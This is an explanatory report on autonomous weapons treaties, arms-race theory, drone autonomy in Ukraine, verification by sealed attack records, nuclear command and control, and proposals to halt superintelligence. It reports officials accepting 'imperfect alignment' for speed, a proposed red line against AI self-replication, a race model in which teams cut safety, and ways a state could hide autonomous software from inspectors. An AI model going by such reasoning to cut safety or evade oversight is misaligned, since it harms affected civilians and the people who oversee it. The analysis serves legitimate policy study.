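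Løvold concludes that governments serious about the problem will now have to pursue a treaty elsewhere. They could ask the General Assembly to open negotiations, or start their own among willing states. Both routes remove the veto, but make it more likely that the main military powers stay away.

**The General Assembly** can start negotiations by majority vote, and its members include more than 60 countries that have not joined the CCW. If about 100 governments really want binding rules, they already have a narrow majority of its 193 members. They might need fewer votes, because abstentions do not count. The UN would also provide staff, a venue and a claim to represent the world, which governments negotiating outside it would have to establish for themselves.

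A majority vote in the UN General Assembly can rescue a treaty that a few governments have blocked. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by more than 150 votes to 3. Russia, China and India abstained, but China joined the treaty in 2020.

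The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a less encouraging example. The Assembly voted in 2016 to open negotiations, and 122 states adopted the treaty in July 2017. No nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations or has joined since. States with the leading armies could easily stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons too if it banned weapons they already had.

The Assembly's supporters would also have to choose a voting rule carefully. If, to reassure the military powers, they agreed to decide by consensus, they would bring back the veto they had left Geneva to avoid. One possible compromise is to try for consensus first and let the Assembly vote if that fails, as happened with the Arms Trade Treaty.

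**A treaty among willing states** is probably the fastest route to a ban. In October 1996 Canada invited other governments to return to Ottawa the next year and sign a ban on anti-personnel mines. By December 1997, 122 had signed. Norway began a similar process on cluster munitions in February 2007, after CCW parties had failed to agree on negotiations, and 107 states adopted that treaty in May 2008. In both cases, only governments that accepted the aim could help write the text, so opponents could not remove its main prohibition.

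These governments could agree on rules that would never pass by consensus, such as the ICRC's ban on targeting people or the deleted paragraph on manufacture and transfer. The rules would bind them, and they could also refuse to sell components for forbidden weapons or to let allies use such weapons from their territory. Companies and banks in those countries might avoid the industry too. But the states whose weapons matter most would not take part. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither the mine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty.

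Supporters of this model argue that a treaty also influences governments that stay outside it, by making the weapon disreputable. Some evidence supports this. The United States hardly used anti-personnel mines after the Gulf War of 1991, although it never joined the ban. But it sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024, when it thought Ukrainian forces needed them. Lithuania left the treaty on cluster munitions in 2025. Like the departures from the mine treaty, these cases suggest that disapproval restrains governments mainly while they feel safe.

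Alliances would cause another difficulty. Belgium, one of the seven states behind the Geneva proposal, belongs to NATO. The treaty would have to specify whether Belgium would break it if a Belgian officer at a NATO headquarters helped plan an operation in which American forces used a banned autonomous munition. The convention on cluster munitions allows its parties, within limits, to take part in operations with states that have not joined. A similar clause would make it easier for allies of the United States to sign a treaty on autonomous weapons, but would weaken the ban in wars they fought alongside American forces.

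Several important governments have said that they prefer to stay in the CCW. In September Russia's delegate called discussions in other forums counterproductive, Britain described the convention as "uniquely suited" to the subject, and China supported developing rules within it. Russia's preference is easy to explain, since it has a veto there. Britain's absence would be a greater loss to a treaty made outside the CCW, because Britain welcomed the experts' report and might join a moderate CCW protocol even though it would not accept the same rules in a rival treaty.

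Leaving the CCW talks could also damage them. After the treaty on cluster munitions took effect, the United States backed a weaker CCW protocol that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. In 2011 about 50 states, many of them parties to the stronger treaty, opposed the protocol because they thought it would make newer models seem acceptable. They may well have been right, but as a result the largest owners of cluster munitions accepted no new limits.

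Governments could pursue both routes for now. The 70 that are ready to negotiate could meet in New York or elsewhere while the experts continue in Geneva. These governments could use the same elements as a first draft and restore what delegations removed in September. If the CCW produced a useful protocol by 2028, they could adopt it there. If one state blocked it again, they would have a text to put to a vote. Small delegations would have to spend time and money on a second set of talks, and opponents might cite those talks as a reason to concede less in the first. But if supporters waited until 2028 to start preparing, armies would have two more years to buy the weapons, and supporters would face the same choice they face now.

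## Would a ban slow an AI arms race, and could it be checked?

In July 2015, a group of AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on autonomous weapons, mainly to prevent an arms race. Their argument, published in the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), would hold even if the weapons always complied with the law of war. An early count by the institute (2015) listed 20,171 signatories, including 2,981 AI and robotics researchers.

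The signatories predicted that if any major military power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable". They argued that these weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no rare or costly materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them. Sooner or later these "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" would reach terrorists, dictators and warlords. The signatories wanted to ban "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", which would let armies keep cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones.

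A ban might slow the spread of these weapons even though terrorists would not sign it. Armed groups get many of their rifles from state arsenals and factories, and if no government mass-produced autonomous weapons, there would be fewer to steal or resell. But the low cost that worried the signatories also makes a ban harder to enforce, because inspectors cannot track a weapon's parts if any electronics shop sells them. One of the letter's drafters wrote in Defense One's *The International-Relations Argument Against Killer Robots* (2015) that anyone could already fit a quadcopter with sensors, software and a gun, though the result would be crude and not very effective against larger weapons. The drafter mainly feared what competing militaries would add to such a design.

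### Is there an AI arms race?

Scharre (2021) argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that there was no AI arms race. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race, in which two or more rivals increase their military spending abnormally fast because they are competing with each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent. Scharre cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. He added that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile.

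The Pentagon requested $53.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group for the 2027 fiscal year, compared with $225.9 million the year before, according to Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*. The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare* notes that this is more than the request for the entire Marine Corps.

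The increase is much smaller than it looks. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the new figure covers "all unmanned efforts", including procurement, maintenance and training, so it includes machines that people steer by remote control. The group could also take up to five years to spend the money, which would be about $10.7 billion a year. That is 0.7 per cent of the administration's proposed $1.5 trillion defence budget, the same share that Scharre considered too small for an arms race. If the group spent it all in two years, the share would be 1.8 per cent. These comparisons are rough because Scharre's figure covered AI research, while the new one covers drones and their upkeep.

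The total proposed budget is roughly 50 per cent larger than the previous year's, an increase that would far exceed Wallace's threshold if Congress approved it. But most of the money is for ships, aircraft, missiles and salaries. Wallace's definition also requires a rival whose spending grows abnormally fast, and China's official defence budget has been growing by about 7 per cent a year. The figures are better evidence of a general American build-up than of an AI arms race.

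Officials' statements fit the idea of a race better. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that military AI "is going to be a race" and "therefore speed wins", according to Lawfare. In September 2026 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in December officials were still setting deadlines to organise it. The Senate Appropriations Committee cites China, Russia, Iran and North Korea to justify more money for drones and other weapons in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

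Other countries have similar plans. China calls its programme "intelligentisation", and in January 2026 its state television showed one soldier controlling more than 200 drones. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* notes that nobody has independently verified that claim. In June the US Air Force ordered two models of uncrewed jet into production, aiming for more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, has called autonomous systems the new nuclear weapons and predicted that countries with them will be protected, according to iDNES.cz's *AI drony samy určí, kdo zemře*.

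Whether there is an arms race therefore depends on the definition. Nobody has shown that spending on military AI passes Wallace's test. If an arms race only requires states to build AI for military advantage and respond to one another's progress, then one is under way, and the clearest evidence comes from Ukraine.

### What have autonomous weapons done in Ukraine?

Russia and Ukraine both jam radio signals so heavily that many remotely controlled drones fail before they reach a target. Russia responded with large numbers of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, and later with drones that relay each other's signals. Ukraine invested more in software on board the drone. Usually, an operator picks a target on a screen and the software keeps the drone locked on to it for the last few seconds, even if jamming cuts the link. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy. The ICRC's definition of an autonomous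 weapon excludes it, because a person has chosen the target.

In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry said that successful strikes using AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year, according to the Hindustan Times. The ministry also said that a human decided when to use the technology. The increase is good evidence that AI guidance is spreading, but not that machines are choosing targets ten times as often.

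The best-documented autonomous attack took place in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. About six small Russian drones with no radio link to their operators flew towards a petrol station 14 kilometres behind the front line. One missed its target, hit the wall of a block of flats and exploded near people sheltering there. Three civilians died, including Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student.

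The wreckage contained video cameras but no antenna for reaching an operator. Two of the drones carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that starts at $249. The Russians had not encrypted the computers, so Ukrainian specialists could see what the software had been trained to attack. They concluded that it had most likely targeted the station's propane tanks. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the New York Times that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians with fully autonomous targeting.

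This evidence is much stronger than a manufacturer's claim or a soldier's account, but it comes from one side in the war. Kramer (2026), who investigated the attack for the New York Times, reports that Ukrainian officials identified the drone. Accounts also differ on how much of the targeting the software did. According to the Hindustan Times, the operators sent the drone to an area without designating a target. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reports that they directed it to a specific petrol station, where it chose its final target. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, calls the attack a less comprehensive form of autonomous targeting and notes that such drones are a small share of the total.

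The disagreement could have legal consequences. When Robert in den Bosch explained the CCW experts' working definition in September, his account implied that a weapon is not autonomous if people have picked out a particular group of targets. Russia could argue that its operators did so by choosing the station. The deaths are weak evidence that software selects targets poorly, since the drone failed to reach the target it had selected, and a human pilot might have hit the same wall.

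| Reported use | Evidence | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Last-mile autonomy, both armies | Routine use, official tests, products on sale | Well established, but a person picks the target |
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Wreckage, readable software, no link to an operator | Strong evidence from Ukrainian investigators |
| Russian V2U and MS001 drones | Hardware that Ukraine captured | Good evidence of the technology, less of particular attacks |
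| Ukrainian "Terminator" drones, about 2024 | Press accounts | A claim that about ten drones searched for and struck targets near Bakhmut |
| Ukrainian swarms, 2025 | Reports from the battlefield | A claim that groups of drones decided when to attack |

International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* describes the two Russian models, and the report about swarms comes from Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* (2025). Drones that coordinate the timing of their attacks with each other may still be attacking targets that a person chose, so even an accurate report of a swarm would not show whether it was an autonomous weapon.

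The war in Ukraine also weakens part of the 2015 letter's argument. The signatories assumed that states would build these weapons because their rivals were. Russia and Ukraine want them largely because the enemy jams their radios. Even if Russia gave up its autonomous drones, Ukraine would still gain by keeping its own as long as Russia kept jamming radios.

### Can talk of a race make it worse?

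Although military AI failed Wallace's test, Scharre described two dangers it poses that do not depend on spending. One is that warfare becomes too fast for people to control. Each army automates more decisions to keep up with its enemy, until neither is ahead and both find it harder to stop a war from escalating. Financial markets have a similar problem, in which programs that trade within milliseconds have contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators can make an exchange halt trading, but war has no equivalent authority to stop the fighting.

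The other danger is that armies skip tests to field a weapon first. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Under pressure to meet its schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous pattern of airflow. That airflow later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The Osprey had no foreign competitor to beat, so officials sometimes cut tests even without a race, but a race would give them another reason to do so.

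Scharre therefore urged governments not to claim that there is an AI arms race, because such claims might lead rivals to take shortcuts. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, had already distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of describing AI development as one. They warned of corner-cutting on safety and governance and of a greater risk of conflict. If officials in Washington believe, even mistakenly, that Beijing is about to field a new weapon, they may rush their own, and Beijing may then take the American rush as proof that it has to hurry too.

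Hegseth's remarks fit this warning closely. He also argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where "imperfect alignment" means that AI does not quite do what people intend. His words show that talk of a race can accompany a willingness to accept less reliable systems. Showing that such talk led to less reliable systems would require records of cancelled or shortened tests.

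The warning also applies to supporters of a ban, since the 2015 letter did much to popularise the phrase "arms race". They can reasonably answer that governments are unlikely to negotiate over a competition nobody mentions. But they could describe particular risks, such as untested drones or battles too fast to stop, without telling every government that it is falling behind.

### The security dilemma as a game

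Scharre prefers to call the competition a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. This can leave everyone worse off, as in a simple game where states A and B each decide whether to build autonomous weapons. The numbers below are illustrative. Higher numbers are better, and A's result comes first in each cell.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
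| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose states A and B each choose whether to build AI weapons. If B holds back, A gets a payoff of 3 by holding back too and 4 by building. If B builds, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by building. A therefore does better by building in either case, and so does B. Both build and get 2, although both would have got 3 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back does not solve it, because each state would gain by breaking the promise.

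Inspections can change the result. Suppose that A and B sign a ban, and that anyone who cheats has a probability *p* of getting caught. If B catches A, B starts building too and A gets 2. If B notices nothing, A gets 4. On average, cheating then gives A

2*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 2*p*.

If B complies, A gets 3 by complying and an expected 4 − 2*p* by cheating, where *p* is the chance of detection. Complying is therefore better for A when *p* is greater than one half. Cheating is worth 3.6 if the chance of detection is 20 per cent, so A should cheat, but it is worth 2.4 if the chance is 80 per cent.

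The threshold of one half depends on the numbers in the table. If building the weapon alone were worth 10 instead of 4, cheating would be worth 10 − 8*p*, and *p* would have to exceed seven-eighths. A ban on a decisive weapon therefore needs much better inspections. If sanctions by other governments left a caught cheater with 1 instead of 2, the original threshold would fall from one half to one third.

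Even good inspections may not be enough if A distrusts B. If A complies while B cheats, A gets 2 when it catches B and can start building, but only 1 when it does not. Let *q* be A's estimate of the probability that B will comply. Complying is A's better choice only if *q* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is two-thirds when *p* is 0.6 and one-quarter when *p* is 0.8. Better inspections therefore make cheating less attractive and also reduce how much trust a state needs before it signs.

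The result changes if states prefer mutual restraint to building alone, so that the two values are swapped and mutual restraint is worth 4 to each state and building alone is worth 3. If B holds back, A now does best by holding back too, even without inspectors. But if A expects B to build, A should still build, because building is then worth 2 and holding back is worth 1. Mutual restraint and mutual building are both stable, and A should hold back if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. In this game, a ban with no verification could work by giving each government a reason to expect restraint from the other.

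The game that states are playing probably depends on the weapon. A drone that keeps working when the enemy jams its radio is useful to an army whatever the enemy does, so it belongs in the first game. A system that could start or widen a war before any general understood what was happening may belong in the second. Scharre notes that militaries want effective control over their own forces, so an unverified ban is most likely to hold for weapons that commanders distrust.

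Unlike the players in the game, real governments face more than one rival, deal with each other repeatedly and may misjudge what a weapon is worth. A state that expects to negotiate with its rival for decades has more to lose from cheating than a player in the game does. But Russia and Ukraine are already at war, so neither has much reason to value the other's future goodwill.

### How likely is a cheat to get caught?

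A state that prepares autonomous software and keeps it for later has almost no chance of being detected. A drone steered by a pilot can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that picks its own targets. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) wrote in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, that converting one into the other could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch". The US Air Force's YFQ-44A, a new uncrewed jet, has switched from one company's autonomy software to another's in mid-flight.

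A ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be far easier to verify, because most of them have no room for a crew. But it would also outlaw the remotely controlled drones that many armies now depend on, and those armies would be very unlikely to accept it.

Gubrud and Altmann argue that a government could not entirely hide a serious programme, because powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive tests. That is plausible for a swarm of hundreds of drones, but a satellite photograph would show the drones and not whether anyone was steering them. An army could also run the software in the background during piloted missions that looked like normal flying, and compare its choices with the pilots'.

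A violation is easier to detect once an army uses the weapon. Suppose that one autonomous attack in a hundred leaves wreckage that investigators can recover and interpret. The chance that at least one attack has exposed the army passes 50 per cent after 69 attacks and reaches about 87 per cent after 200. A long campaign would therefore be hard to conceal, even if almost every attack went undetected.

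This calculation could fail if drones become harder to inspect. Investigators could read the Zaporizhzhia drone's computer because it wasn't encrypted, and Russia can easily encrypt future drones. It could also fail if an army saved its autonomous weapons for the first days of a major war and launched thousands at once. Its enemy would then get proof a few weeks later, too late for it to be much use.

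### Sealed records of each attack

Because nobody can prove that a piece of software does not exist, Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking something else. An army would have to show, after a suspicious attack, that a person had ordered it. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, explains that this turns an impractical search for autonomy into a test of human control. The scheme would work as follows:

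1. When an operator orders an attack, the control console saves a record of what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the commander.
2. A sealed device on the console calculates a "hash" from this record, a short string of characters that would no longer match if anyone changed even one bit of the record. The device stores the hash with the exact time. Gubrud and Altmann call it a "glass box" because its design would be public.
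3. The console sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the weapon, which also notes when the weapon fires.
4. International inspectors regularly collect the hashes. The records themselves stay with the army, and the hashes reveal nothing about them.
5. If another state alleges an illegal attack, the army hands over the record for that attack. Inspectors calculate its hash again and compare it with the one they collected.

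The scheme's main strength is that it protects military secrets. An army would have to open its records only for an inquiry into a particular attack, or perhaps for a few random checks. It could also use the records to disprove a false accusation, which gives honest governments a reason to take part. If the weapon fired before the console recorded an order, or without any order, the army would have to explain why.

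Gubrud and Altmann present the scheme only as a first sketch, and it has several weaknesses. A matching hash proves that nobody has altered the record since the attack, but not that the operator made a real decision. Software could choose 50 targets an hour while a tired soldier pressed a button for each one, and every record would look perfect. The proposed treaty would require commanders to have enough information to judge a target without relying on the machine's assessment, but a video of someone's hands cannot show whether that person used the information.

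A cheating army could also leave the glass boxes off its secret weapons. Inspectors would then have records only for the registered drones. An unregistered drone in the wreckage would be strong evidence of cheating, but inspectors would have to find it and establish whose it was.

Records would be least reliable under jamming, which is when armies most want autonomy. Suppose an operator picks out a tank, orders the attack and loses the radio link a moment later. The drone's software completes the attack, which the proposed treaty might well allow. But if the link failed before the hash arrived, the box on the drone would contain no sign of a human order. The console's record would support the army's account, but it could not prove that this drone had received the command.

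Costs have also changed since 2013, when Gubrud and Altmann were thinking mainly of large, reusable drones. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a last-mile autonomy module from $150, and drones that carry such modules usually fly only once. A tamper-proof recorder could cost as much as the rest of the electronics, and the drone's explosion would often destroy it. The scheme is much more realistic for a $30 million jet that returns after each mission.

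Gubrud and Altmann would support the records with national laws, inspections of factories and bases, and a duty on soldiers and citizens to report violations. The duty to report may be the most useful of these, because an engineer who wrote the forbidden software knows what no inspector could find. A defector revealed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme. But a government cannot count on someone coming forward, and dictatorships are better than democracies at frightening potential informers into silence.

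For a ban on using autonomous weapons, *p* might exceed one half in a long war with plenty of wreckage, but it would probably be far lower for a ban on developing or possessing them.

### Ban the weapons or manage the race?

Geist (2016) thought in *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race* that the letter's signatories had missed their chance. AI research has had close ties to defence for decades, and he argued that a race was already well under way. He wanted AI researchers to develop a "security culture", monitor new weapons technology and hold informal talks, which diplomats call "Track II" talks, with experts in rival countries. He hoped these talks would help lead to treaties.

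Scharre disagrees with Geist about whether there is a race but recommends similar steps. He wants governments to improve their own testing, share some information about their testing methods, and fund visible safety research, which rivals are more likely to believe than a speech. These measures are much easier to start than a ban. A state can improve its tests without anyone's consent, and it benefits from weapons that work properly even if its rivals do nothing.

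However, efforts to manage the race are also hard to verify. An army can secretly skip the careful tests it promised, just as it can secretly load forbidden software. Informal talks among scientists also do little to restrain a defence minister who believes that speed wins. In the ten years since Geist's article, autonomous weapons have moved from the laboratory to the front line.

Supporters of a ban reply that states often obey rules even when nobody verifies compliance. Gubrud and Altmann list the bans on expanding bullets, on fragments that X-rays cannot detect and on blinding lasers, none of which provides for inspections. Armies had less use for those weapons than they have for autonomous drones, so the examples show only that inspections are not always necessary. A ban can also make a weapon disreputable, so a government caught violating it may suffer politically, which in the game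 has the same effect as sanctions.

A ban could also deter suppliers. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 Statement to United Nations on Behalf of LAWS Open Letter Signatories* reports that nearly 240 organisations had pledged not to help develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons. A pledge is harder to keep when a company's own government is the customer. In 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to allow all lawful uses of their models, and Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Cipher Brief reports that the impasse led the Pentagon to designate certain American AI firms as supply chain risks. In a country that had joined a ban, the law would have supported the company's refusal to allow autonomous weapons.

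This pressure would work best on weapons that need advanced models or specialised engineers. It would do little to restrict the computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone, Nvidia's Jetson Orin. Nvidia says it designs the Jetson Orin for civilian robots and does not sell it in Russia, but buyers can get it from resellers. The Missile Technology Control Regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement, the two main agreements on such exports, do not cover these chips or the autonomy software for small drones. Governments could extend the agreements, but they would find it hard to keep a $249 product that students use away from a determined army.

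Geist also pointed out that some of the riskiest military uses of AI do not select and engage targets themselves, which is a more serious objection for anyone who hopes a ban would slow the whole race. A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover software such as Israel's Lavender and The Gospel, which reportedly propose targets for an officer to approve, although the Israeli army disputes that description of Lavender. A government that gave up autonomous drones could move the same engineers and money into software that proposes targets faster than its officers can check them, and its rivals would still have the same reasons to keep up.

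## Does the argument extend to nuclear command and superintelligence?

A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover software that could help start a nuclear war, or companies building a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Either could kill far more people than any drone. Several nuclear powers have promised that people will decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, but the United States and China have not agreed even to slow down AI development.

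### Who decides to launch?

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary made the same point.

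The promise required little change from either country. Sullivan acknowledged that neither had been about to hand its nuclear weapons to AI, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). An automatic launch system would endanger the government that owned it, so leaders have good reason to refuse one whatever their rivals do. Such a system is most tempting to a government that fears an attack could kill its leaders before they respond. The Soviet Union built Perimeter for that situation in the 1980s, but even that system reportedly left the launch to a few officers in a bunker.

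The Lima statement also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. If software had replaced him and sent the Kremlin a confident warning, a human would still have decided whether to fire, but with false information and only minutes to think.

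### Why did three nuclear powers vote against human control?

The UN General Assembly tried to close this gap on 1 December 2025 with resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In it, states demand human control and oversight of all command, control and communications systems for nuclear weapons until those weapons are gone. They also urge nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines confirming that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The resolution lists the risks of hacking, false outputs and less time for leaders to respond.

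The General Assembly adopted the resolution on AI in nuclear command by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it. China, India and Pakistan did not, though the list does not show whether they supported it, abstained or missed the vote. The resolution on autonomous weapons received 46 more votes in favour the same day.

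France, Britain and the United States had already explained their opposition in the First Committee. In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), they objected that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. They also repeated their commitment to human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use.

The objection has some basis, because the only benefit the resolution mentions is that AI might help to verify and support disarmament. It leaves out that software could compare satellite and radar data and catch a false alarm like the one in 1983. But that omission is a weak reason to oppose a demand that the three governments say they already meet.

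The difference in scope is probably a better explanation, although the three governments did not give it. Their promise covers "critical" actions, and each government decides which actions count. The resolution would require people to oversee the whole system and governments to publish how they ensured this. According to an analysis from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, major nuclear powers voted no to avoid future commitments that might constrain their strategy.

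The resolution also links human control to disarmament. Zimbabwe (2025) said it voted in favour because nuclear weapons must stay under human control until states eliminate them, and not "as a license" for their use. France, Britain and the United States reject the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, so they had reason to distrust a text that appealed to the treaty's supporters. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, also withheld its support, abstaining and citing the balance between AI's opportunities and risks, according to Transcend Media Service's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*.

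The gap between the two groups remained a year later. On 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the nuclear ban treaty called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, but all nine stayed away from the conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026). There is wide agreement that a person should decide whether to launch, but governments disagree about how much of the system behind that decision other states may regulate.

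### What did Trump and Xi agree?

Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

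Taken literally, that would be a much broader promise than the one in Lima, because it would also cover conventional weapons. But Bessent then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and he did not define "major". An autonomous drone attack on one soldier would presumably not count as a major action.

The evidence for an agreement comes almost entirely from Bessent. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentioned the agreement. China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a vaguer account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government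 has explained how the understanding would work. The two leaders very likely discussed human control of AI, but it is not clear that China accepted Bessent's version.

An understanding this vague could still be useful if officers on both sides turned it into a list of decisions that software may not make. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research group, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure might come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He added that China's army wants AI to decide faster than its enemies.

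### From red lines to a draft treaty

Proposals on superintelligence go much further than requiring a person in the chain of command. On 22 September 2025, the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa presented a "global call for AI red lines" at the UN General Assembly. More than 200 politicians, scientists and other public figures signed it, including ten Nobel laureates. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on AI uses and behaviours that should never be acceptable. They suggested several possible red lines, such as lethal autonomous weapons and AI systems that copy themselves without permission, but left the choice to governments.

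A month later the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement. The proposed prohibition is closer to a moratorium than to the ban on blinding lasers, since it includes conditions for ending it. But the statement does not specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

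In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, published a draft treaty. Scher and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have the United States and China lead a coalition with the following rules:

- Nobody may train an AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Inspectors would monitor training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴.
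- Owners must keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, a widely used AI processor, in a facility that inspectors can monitor.
- States must stop research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify.
- Parties may respond to a dangerous violation with measures that range from sanctions to, as a last resort, sabotage of or attacks on the hardware.

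People could keep using existing AI applications, but the treaty's limit on training would be strict. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times as many as the treaty would allow.

Legislators have also proposed banning the development of superintelligence. In September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to do so, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced one in the US Congress. Even if both became law, developers could continue in other countries.

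### Slowing down without a ban

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 calls for tools to slow AI development rather than a ban on it. Governments may accept this more easily, because they could develop a way to monitor or pause training before agreeing on when to use it, but they may then never use it.

The US-China dialogue is even more modest. It grew out of Xi's visit to the White House in September 2026, where he urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). In its account of the talks, China proposed that the two countries continue a dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026).

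Bessent described the plan in a speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two governments expect to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and have agreed on a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that they have not promised to slow down. The channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway program for an attack, so it would be worth having even if neither ever accepted a ban.

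The November summit brought Trump and Xi no closer to limits on AI development. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) was published on the day they met. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which he called "almost completely good". Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres.

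### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed why such a competition might be dangerous in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its progress equals its capability minus its safety level, so every precaution slows it down. The team with the most progress wins, and the probability that its AI works as intended equals its safety level. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster for everyone.

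A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and if it is 0, the team does not care who wins.

In one example, two teams have an enmity of 1, and both know that the leader is 0.2 ahead in capability. If both choose full safety, the leader wins. But the team behind can overtake the leader by giving up slightly more than 0.2 of its own safety, and it prefers a risky victory to a defeat. The leader responds by cutting its own safety. This continues until the team behind has no safety left to give up, and the leader wins with a safety level of 0.2. The chance of disaster is 80 per cent, although both teams would have preferred a safe race.

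When teams know each other's capability, the winner's safety level is Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is the leader's advantage. A close race is therefore more dangerous than one with a large lead.

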